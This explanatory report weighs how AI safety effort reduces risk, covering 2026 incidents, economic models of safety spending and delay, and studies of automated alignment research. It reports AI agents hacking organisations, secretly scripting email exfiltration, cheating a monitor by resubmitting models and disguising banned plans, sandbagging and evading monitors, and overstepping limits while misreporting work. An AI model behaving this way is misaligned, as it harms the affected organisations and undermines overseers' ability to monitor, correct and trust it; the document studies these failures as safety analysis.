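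On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

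Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest AI model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, he considers a complete stop both infeasible and undesirable, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

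### Whether the effort came in time

These events in 2026 support part of the claim that effort rises with danger. Both companies went beyond statements by giving up training time and moving skilled staff, even though this could set them back in a close race.

But most of the effort came late. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access on 26 May. Anthropic's training delay is the best example of a company acting before an incident, though Amodei announced it four months after Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

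A delay like this matters more as the danger grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of AI carries a 2% monthly risk of catastrophe until companies respond, and 0.1% afterwards. Over two years the total risk would be about 2% with an immediate response, 6% if the response took two months, 22% if it took a year, and 38% if it never came. So even if companies would respond eventually, a special push to make them respond sooner could greatly reduce the risk. In this example, shortening the delay from a year to two months would remove 16 percentage points.

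The response also owed something to people who pushed for it. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports growing calls in July for OpenAI to explain what had happened. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the company should share far more details so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI published its full report a month later. It might have done so anyway, but Narayanan and Kapoor credit the AI safety community with keeping up pressure on companies. If they are right, campaigning that sceptics consider unnecessary produced part of the effort that sceptics expect to happen without it.

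How much the new effort achieved depends partly on how much was needed. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, as Amodei says, but only about a ninetieth of the decade in Plan A. OpenAI's two general pauses add up to 25 days. A few weeks of engineering may reduce the risk substantially if misalignment mostly takes the form of agents escaping from badly secured tests. But if Kokotajlo is right that even a few months would be too short, both companies are still far from doing enough.

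### Failures that are hidden or final

The strongest objection to relying on such responses is that people can respond only to failures they notice and survive. The July agents were easy to investigate once somebody looked, because they reasoned in readable text and discussed their plans on a message board. An AI that reasoned in a form nobody could read, or could detect when it was being monitored, would leave much less evidence. Even the clumsy failures of 2026 took time to find. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only by going back through old test runs, and OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions after a later review of its agents' activity.

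Some of the agents' behaviour was already covert. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, in which case a safety measure created a different safety problem.

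Narayanan and Kapoor answer with what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue agents became widely known in 2026, while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, so the warning came early. That is good news, but it also fits MIRI's view, because MIRI expects weak systems to misbehave clumsily too. The two views differ about whether warnings will continue once AIs can hide their failures or take over at the first serious attempt, and the incidents of 2026 can't settle that.

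Preparing for a hidden or final failure means spending money before there is an incident to point to. Amodei has proposed compulsory testing and independent evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, partly to prepare in this way. But many people want to see the danger first. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. A government that waited for a demonstration of AI takeover would have no chance to act on it, although waiting for such evidence is sensible for most risks.

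## How returns to safety spending are modelled

Anyone who funds safety work before a disaster has to guess how much it will reduce the risk, and a response curve makes that guess explicit by plotting risk against effort. Nobody has measured this curve for AI, so economists and philosophers have assumed a shape and worked out how much to spend, or how long to wait, if that shape is right. Their answers on spending range from nothing to more than a quarter of national income, and much of that variation comes from their assumptions about the curve.

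### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt gave the simplest derivation in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He imagines a problem that stays unsolved until the resources put into it reach a fixed threshold, and is then solved all at once. Often nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 units of effort, should have more than about a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

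Someone that ignorant has little reason to think one doubling of effort more likely than another to solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests spreading the probability evenly over doublings, which means evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the threshold lies somewhere between x and y units, the chance that z units are enough is

chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

This is the number of doublings from x to z, divided by the number from x to y. If failing to solve alignment always means catastrophe, the risk is the part of the range that nobody has covered yet:

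risk = ln(y ÷ z) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Suppose that alignment needs between 10 and 10,000 units of spending, where a unit might be a million dollars, and that each tenfold step in this range holds a third of the probability. That is just concentrated enough to fail Cotton-Barratt's test. The range contains almost exactly ten doublings, so each doubling of spending removes about 10 percentage points of risk. Going from 100 to 200 units cuts the risk from 67% to 57%. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units also removes 10 points, but costs ten times as much. The elasticity of risk with respect to spending still strengthens as the risk shrinks, from about −0.24 for the doubling from 100 to 200 units to −1 for the one from 2,500 to 5,000.

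The curve is smooth only because nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is at 3,000 units, the true risk stays at 100% until that point and then drops to zero, so a funder who has paid for 500 units will not have reduced it. For a whole research field with many separate problems, Cotton-Barratt expects the actual returns to be logarithmic too.

Funders can also learn from failure. If researchers have used 100 units without finding a solution, and would have noticed one, the threshold must be above 100 units, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success instead of 10%. Recognising a solution is hard in alignment, because a scheming AI could make an unsolved problem look solved.

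Cotton-Barratt mentions two cases where the assumption fails. Any solution may require a large amount of predictable work, so that success is impossible below, say, 1,000 units and fairly likely just above that. Or there may be a slow method that is sure to work at 100,000 units, with some chance of finding a shortcut before then. Kokotajlo's plan to put a billion honest AIs to work on the problem depends on something like the slow method working.

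A forum commenter proposed a similar rule for AI safety while correcting a calculation that had used a researcher's average effect instead of the marginal one. Under this rule, each doubling of total quality-adjusted effort removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk over some range, perhaps 5–10%. That corresponds to an elasticity between −0.07 and −0.15. Halving the risk takes about 95 times as much effort at 10% per doubling and nearly 12,000 times as much at 5%.

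The two rules treat very hard problems differently. If risk falls by equal percentage points, it reaches zero at the top of the range, but if it falls by equal percentages, it never does. The Global Priorities Project article also covers the second case, using a Pareto distribution, in which difficulty has no upper limit. Another commenter objected to any such rule, arguing that a brilliant individual might have no chance of solving AI safety alone while a whole organisation did. In that case, returns to spending would be low at first and then high, and neither rule would fit.

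### Safe anyway, lost anyway, or decided by effort

A problem may also be impossible. Cotton-Barratt told a reader that one can then multiply the value of working on it by the chance that it is possible. For misaligned AI the same correction applies at the other end, because the problem may take care of itself. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the world is safe whatever people do, a 40% chance that effort decides the outcome, and a 30% chance that the world is lost whatever people do. Then

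risk = 30% + 40% × (chance that effort falls short in a world where it matters)

The risk is 70% with no effort and 30% with unlimited effort. If difficulty in the middle group is again spread evenly between 10 and 10,000 units, going from 100 to 200 units lowers the risk from 57% to 53%. Each doubling now removes 4 points instead of 10, because effort affects the outcome in only 40% of cases. The average elasticity over the whole range is only about −0.12, even though the risk falls by 40 percentage points.

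The people in the earlier sections can all use this formula with different weights. The meaning of "anyway" depends on the least and the most effort each person has in mind, so the table gives both. Only the first two rows use figures that people gave, and the rest are illustrations.

| View | Least effort | Most effort | Safe anyway | Decided by effort | Lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | None | What he expects | 50% | 35% | 15% |
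| Medians in Bensinger's survey | Actual research | 10,000 top researchers for 200 years | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| A supporter of Plan A | A race | A decade of cooperation | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| A supporter of a halt, on research money | Today's budget | Ten times as much | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| The same person, on a halt | Today's budget | A halt until alignment is solved | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| A sceptic who trusts society to respond | No response | A prompt response | 88% | 12% | 0% |
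| A sceptic who thinks AI is almost never dangerous | No response | A prompt response | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |

The supporter of a halt appears in two rows with very different weights, although their views are the same in both. So part of the dispute over whether effort matters is about how much effort to consider possible. The last two rows show two kinds of sceptic, both of whom could report a risk of about 0.1%.

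The formula also helps interpret Bensinger's survey, in which a huge research effort seemed to reduce existential risk by about 20 points. If the actual effort before human-level AI were 4,000 researcher-years, two million would be nine doublings more, and with logarithmic returns each doubling would remove about 2 points. That is a small return for doubling a field, though a 2-point reduction in existential risk would still be worth a great deal of money.

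### Jones's model

How much to spend on AI safety depends on the value placed on the lives saved. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes that value from American safety policy and adds a curve for how risk responds to spending. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks what share of income a typical, selfish person would give up to make extinction less likely. The danger comes once, after ten years in his main case, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives.

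If G is total spending measured in years of GDP (10% of GDP for ten years makes G = 1), his response curve is

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

- δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which he sets at 1%.
- φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. He uses 50%.
- ξ is the share of this removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would remove, again 50%.

The three kinds of world are the 99% that are safe regardless of safety spending, the 0.5% that are lost regardless, and the 0.5% where the outcome depends on spending. Spending the first full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, and each further year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains.

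American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or some 180 times yearly consumption per person. Jones scales this down to about 120 because ten years will have passed and people discount the future slightly. The best spending share s then satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × remaining risk × value of remaining life in years of consumption

where the elasticity has its minus sign removed. As a first rough answer, Jones multiplies 0.01 by 1% by 180 and gets 1.8%. The full solution is much larger, because on his curve the elasticity at the best level of spending is about 0.27. These are some of his results, with one change at a time:

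| Change from the main case | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
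| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future generations get some weight | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones supports spending such large sums with the example of Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He admits that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount.

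The published shares look too high by Jones's own figures, though. In the main case, each person gives up 15.8% of about $56,000 a year for ten years, or $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The equation includes the full effect of ten years of spending on the risk but only one year of the cost, because it measures the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption.

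If one counts all ten years of cost, the first dollar in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The 15.8% figure is then optimal for a starting risk of 10% instead of 1%. Many of the people in the earlier sections put the risk from AI at 10% or more, so Jones's conclusion could still hold for them, but not for someone who accepts his 1%, at least on this response curve.

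### How effective the money has to be

Jones doesn't measure ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and his answer depends heavily on it. His published equation gives zero spending if ξ is below about 15%. The best share of GDP to spend is 13.6% when ξ is 30%, peaks at nearly 16% when ξ is around 45%, and falls to 6.9% when ξ is 99%. These figures again assume a starting risk of 10% and ten years of costs. The best share is low if spending hardly reduces the risk, and also if spending works so well that a small amount is enough.

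Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn parameters to account for uncertainty. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. But he drew ξ evenly between 0 and 99%, which makes ineffective spending quite unlikely. With the other parameters at their main values, only 15% of such draws fall below the cut-off. About 59% would fall below it if he had drawn ξ evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 99%, as Cotton-Barratt would for a quantity of unknown size. The problem with the units also affects the simulations, and with all the costs included, the best share would probably be zero in most of them.

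The shape of the curve matters as much as ξ. On Jones's curve, the first trillion dollars of safety spending (American GDP is roughly $29 trillion a year) removes 2.4% of the removable risk and the second removes 2.3%, so returns barely diminish until spending becomes enormous. The first billion removes about as much risk as the hundredth. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton-Barratt's picture of a field where the first people to arrive find the easiest gains.

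An alternative assumption is that removing the half of the risk that Jones treats as removable would take between $10 billion and $10 trillion, with each doubling in that range equally likely. With a starting risk of 1% and all costs included, the best amount to spend is then about 0.9% of GDP a year for ten years, or $2.6 trillion in total, which has an 80% chance of being enough to remove that half. Under Jones's own curve, the best amount is zero for the same risk and value of life. Both curves are guesses, and his paper gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

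Jones also leaves out delay. In his model, AI arrives on the same date however much people spend, and the only kind of effort is spending on research, which supporters of a halt consider nearly useless. They would set φ close to zero for research and far higher for a halt.

### Cost-benefit arguments without a full curve

A government considering one programme needs to know only what it costs and how much risk it removes, not the whole response curve. Shulman and Thornley take this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They aim to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They say the usual argument, which rests on the vast number of future people, goes too far because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

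The estimate of the danger starts from Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years, which are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The estimate includes only events that kill at least five billion of the world's fewer than nine billion people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. This is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

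AI accounts for a little under 0.6 percentage points of that 1%. At $10 million a life, a $100 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers each American's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, a two-hundredth of the risk from AI. A funder can be very unsure how risk responds to spending and still believe that some programme would achieve that. But someone who thinks all present research is misdirected would disagree, and a low threshold doesn't prove that any given programme meets it.

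The assumption that risk is constant per decade is a weak point. Shulman and Thornley note that the period of greatest risk from AI may be more than ten years away, but for people who expect superintelligence by 2030, the risk figure is far too low. Shulman and Thornley also treat an AI catastrophe as one that kills most people. A takeover that left people alive but powerless would count for much less in a calculation based on the value of lives saved.

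They do make one claim that depends on the shape of the curve. They argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as policy that gave future generations overwhelming weight. A government following the second policy would be willing to spend vastly more, so the claim can hold only if most of the extra spending would reduce risk very little. That is plausible if returns diminish sharply, as they do once a programme has removed nearly all the risk that money can remove. If the curve is flat at first and steep later, the government willing to spend more might remove far more risk.

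Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, look at the value of removing the risk entirely. They are economists, and they build up the risk from four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it then takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an AI which starts out aligned can't correct its goals later (p₄). Their "takeover" includes cases where people hand over decisions willingly. The total is

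p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner find that a benevolent planner would pay a lot to eliminate the risk from misaligned AI and, if that were impossible, might prefer not to build such AI. The planner would accept the risk only if human wellbeing could rise without limit as people got richer, and even then would pay very large sums for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety. But their model has no function linking spending to any of the four probabilities. A high willingness to pay for eliminating the risk doesn't by itself show that the world should spend more on safety work that may not reduce it.

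Their formula is more useful for showing how one kind of effort can remove only part of the risk. In a case they call radically agnostic, all four probabilities are 50% and the total risk is 19%. If alignment research then made every AI aligned at the start, the risk would fall only to 12.5%, because half of those AIs would still go wrong later. That kind of work alone could remove at most a third of the risk, so Jones's φ would be one third. Halving the chance of arrival or of takeover, however, would halve the total.

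### How fast safety improves, and how long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models safety effort as time spent waiting. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched if each year of delay makes it safer but many of them die in the meantime. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well, because it would cure ageing. On those numbers, launching at once gives a longer life expectancy than never launching unless the chance of extinction is above 97%.

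In his basic timing model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage g each year. Let p₀ be the risk of launching now, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r = −ln(1 − g). Then

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. For a starting risk of 50% it gives these delays:

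| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best length of delay depends mostly on the rate of safety progress. It is longest at intermediate rates, because very slow progress isn't worth waiting for and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. At 10% a year, the best delay is about a decade, as in Plan A. At 1% a year, someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a 50% chance of extinction rather than wait. That result is alarming, and it is a good reason to want better evidence about the rate.

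The starting risk doesn't affect the last column, because a planner who follows the formula launches when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). If a discovery halves the starting risk from 50% to 25% and progress stays at 10% a year, the best delay shrinks from 9.4 years to 2.8, and the risk at launch is 19% either way. The shorter wait prevents many deaths from other causes, but the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same. The launch becomes safer only if progress is faster or the planner doesn't use the improvement to launch sooner.

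Binder (2021) raised a related worry in an earlier model of the same kind, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Selfish actors who value their own survival may accept bigger gambles than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. Neither model proves that developers behave this way, but a response curve that ignores this possibility could overstate how much safety research reduces risk.

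Bostrom doesn't think progress would be steady. In a longer version of his model, researchers improve safety at a moderate rate until they have a system that could become superintelligent. They then learn very quickly for weeks or months, because they can test the system itself and use it in their work. Progress stays fast for about a year, slows for several more, and ends in a long tail of fundamental research. On this curve, Bostrom favors being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it can make sense to reach the capability sooner and that it is usually best to pause for months or a few years once it exists.

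This depends on the burst of learning actually happening, which it probably would if the failures were visible. But the final system would also be the most able to deceive its testers, and MIRI's argument about the first critical try implies that some of the most important failures would appear only after launch. If so, Bostrom's short pause would come when researchers are easiest to fool. He recognises that pausing then is also hard for a company whose rivals are only months behind.

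His preference for short delays depends on leaving out possible future generations. Counting them would justify a much longer wait to lower the risk, as his earlier work argued. He advises readers, in a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

### Replacing the assumptions with data

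Researchers could check parts of each assumption:

| Model | Assumed effect of effort on risk | Data that could replace the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Each doubling removes the same number of percentage points | The work that comparable research problems took, including those that people gave up on |
| The forum comment | Each doubling removes the same percentage of the remaining risk | Failure rates after several doublings of safety work on similar systems |
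| Three kinds of world | Effort matters only in the middle group | Whether methods that work on weaker AIs keep working on stronger ones |
| Jones | Each extra year of GDP removes the same share of the removable risk, down to a floor | The fall in failures per dollar, and the level at which more money stops helping |
| Shulman and Thornley | Some affordable programmes remove enough risk to justify their cost | The costs and effects of particular programmes |
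| Growiec and Prettner | None, since they value removing the risk without saying how | Separate estimates of the four probabilities at different budgets |
| Bostrom | Each year removes a fixed percentage, or a percentage that changes by stage | Yearly failure rates at a fixed level of capability, before and after researchers have the final system |

A survey could collect some of this cheaply by asking experts for each of the four probabilities separately and varying the budget. Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked for the probabilities separately. Representative records of past research would be harder to collect, because solved problems are better documented than abandoned ones, and a sample of successes would make effort look more productive than it is.

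A few good measurements would not determine the shape of the curve. If researchers knew that the risk was 67% with 100 units of effort and 57% with 200, a curve that falls by equal percentage points per doubling would imply a risk of 33% with 1,000 units and zero with 10,000. A curve that removes the same percentage of the remaining risk with each doubling would give 39% and 23%. An exponential curve of Jones's type, without a floor, would give 15% and practically zero. All three curves fit both measurements, but their estimates for 1,000 units differ by up to 24 points. A programme on the scale of Plan A would lie far outside any range that researchers have observed.

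Modellers can't observe the risk of catastrophe, so they would have to use failures in tests as a substitute. If safety work halves the rate at which an AI lies to its users, the chance of takeover might also halve. But it might barely change if the AIs most likely to take over are those that never lie when they could be caught.

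## What money, time and AI labour have achieved for alignment

AI companies already measure failures in tests, and some report how much a particular piece of safety work reduced those failures. Drawing general lessons from these results requires knowing what kind of effort produced them, because money, time and AI labour can't always replace one another.

### Why more staff can't always replace years

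In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI gives a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

On these numbers, 20 researchers would need 50 years, and 40 would need 25, with four of them on the long pieces and 36 on the short ones. Eighty researchers would still need 25 years, because the long pieces can't be finished any sooner. Soares points out that if dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the shorter work, because only 24 years remain for the long pieces.

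Soares expects the parts of alignment research that take longest to be theory. He doubts that anyone could produce something like general relativity without several years of uninterrupted thought, and he thinks a field sometimes has to wait for a younger generation to replace a bad set of concepts. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people. He has also noticed that the most able newcomers to alignment usually start a new line of research instead of joining an existing one, so quadrupling a team of them would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. Funding more lines of research improves the odds of success but doesn't shorten the wait. If ten lines each have an independent 10% chance of success after thirty years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

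One reader objected that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide among many people. Engineering, the reader said, can go much faster when enough people work on it, as it does in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that an enormous number of engineers could help once somebody did. If that is right, extra money would achieve little until then and a lot afterwards.

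Another reader doubted that a full theory is necessary and, like Karnofsky, thought rough methods might be enough if each generation of AI helps with the next. A third guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic design of human-level AI and reaching strong superintelligence is worth about 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Lengthening that interval from one year to ten would then be worth only 2–3%, which is a lot for a single policy but far less than supporters of Plan A hope for. Someone else expected the interval to be negative because people would build superintelligence before they understood it.

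### Why it matters which systems researchers can study

Some research has to wait until a suitable AI exists. A commenter under Soares's note gives an example from interpretability. People can make little sense of the parts of a small network trained to read handwritten digits, but they can mostly understand those of a much larger network trained on a huge collection of photographs. Researchers who had only the small network might have given up.

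Some people argue from such cases that the world should continue building more capable AI, because alignment researchers need something like the dangerous system to study. Soares thinks this help would come too late. By the time such a system exists, he expects that other developers will be close behind, much of the key knowledge will be public, and people will persuade themselves that it is fine to continue. The world might have many alignment researchers in those last years, but that wouldn't help with theory that takes decades to develop.

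A year of delay therefore mostly helps theorists if it comes early and people who run experiments if it comes late. Bostrom's preference for a pause at the very end makes sense if researchers lack experiments on the final system, whereas a long halt now makes more sense if they lack theory.

AI labour could in principle make up for both shortages. At the speeds that Greenblatt and Kokotajlo assume, AIs could do decades of thinking in months, and many copies could share the work that is easy to divide. Experiments would speed up less, because AI researchers would still have to wait for long training runs to finish.

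Checking the work is a bigger problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment could fail even if the AIs don't sabotage the research and appear to find a solution. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks where people struggle to tell good work from bad, and AIs could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. A company would then train its next system in the false belief that it had solved the problem. Finding no solution would be less dangerous, because the company would know the problem was still unsolved.

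### Ten failures that AI researchers reduced

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, avoided the checking problem by choosing tasks with existing tests. Two of the three were at Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 served as the automated researcher. Its task was to reduce ten well-known failures, one at a time, in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

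For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could read the scores and build on one another's code. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

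The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the shares of the gap closed using a geometric mean, which lowers a method's score sharply if it does badly on any one test. Shares of 80% and 5% have an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

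Scores rose for all ten failures. In every case, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the untrained model in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over up to five turns of conversation. When agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't generalise.

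The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each published on at least one of the ten failures.

| | Human researchers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 30 ideas, covering seven failures | About 150 scored methods per failure |
| Time | Up to 8 hours per person | Up to 48 hours per failure, with five agents |
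| Feedback | None | A score after each attempt |
| Cost per hour | $150 each | About $4 each, plus the chips |

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, not counting the chips, while eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities.

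This doesn't show that the AI is a better researcher. The humans had one attempt each and never saw a result, and the best of 150 noisy scores will look better than it is. Chen and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that people should choose the tests, let AIs search for promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves. A fairer contest would give people as many attempts as the AI, but few funders would pay for that at $150 an hour. In a cleaner comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

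The agents relied heavily on earlier human research. Without the survey of published work, the share of the gap they closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run. Almost all (98%) of the methods they proposed for sycophancy had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. When an AI judge accepted only novel methods, the agents found some, and the winning one did much better in audits of power seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy. In Soares's terms, the study is good evidence that AI labour can get through the 900 person-years cheaply, but it doesn't show whether AIs could also do the four long pieces.

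The agents' speed also depended on the experiments being short. Five agents testing one method each per round need 30 rounds to test 150 methods, which takes 15 hours if each training run lasts half an hour. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked on a task for three days, the same 30 rounds would take three months. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

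Another experiment resembles the plan to have each generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on a general capability index). The early version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally provides. In the best attempt, it trained on only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet had optimised for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the two versions are probably less close overall than these scores suggest.

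A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others made training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But Chen and colleagues admit that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, whereas a scheming researcher would try hard.

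### Where effort fell short

Large companies spend far more on alignment than a few days of agents' time, and they have to align models whose abilities keep growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, describes improvements to alignment at several stages of training. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

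Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages inside ordinary text. Because Astra evaded monitors mainly when instructed to, these results are better evidence of what it can do than of what it would do unprompted.

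Lower monitorability makes the fall in flags harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 90% of cases, giving 90 flags. If Astra gets 45 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times under an equally good monitor, or 100 times under a monitor that catches only 45%. The second possibility is probably too pessimistic for ordinary tasks, where monitors can watch what a model does as well as what it writes. But both would produce the same number of flags, and the difference matters most for an AI that wants to hide something. A LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra*, rejects drawing broad conclusions about alignment from everyday tasks, and criticises Anthropic for doing so too.

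At the end of September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal could not identify (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

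The new model was better at completing complex tasks, and part of that improvement may have caused the trouble. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, and more likely to continue without permission or to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to train a model to overcome obstacles without also training it to overstep limits. This is a small example of a safety tax, because a safer model would leave more work unfinished.

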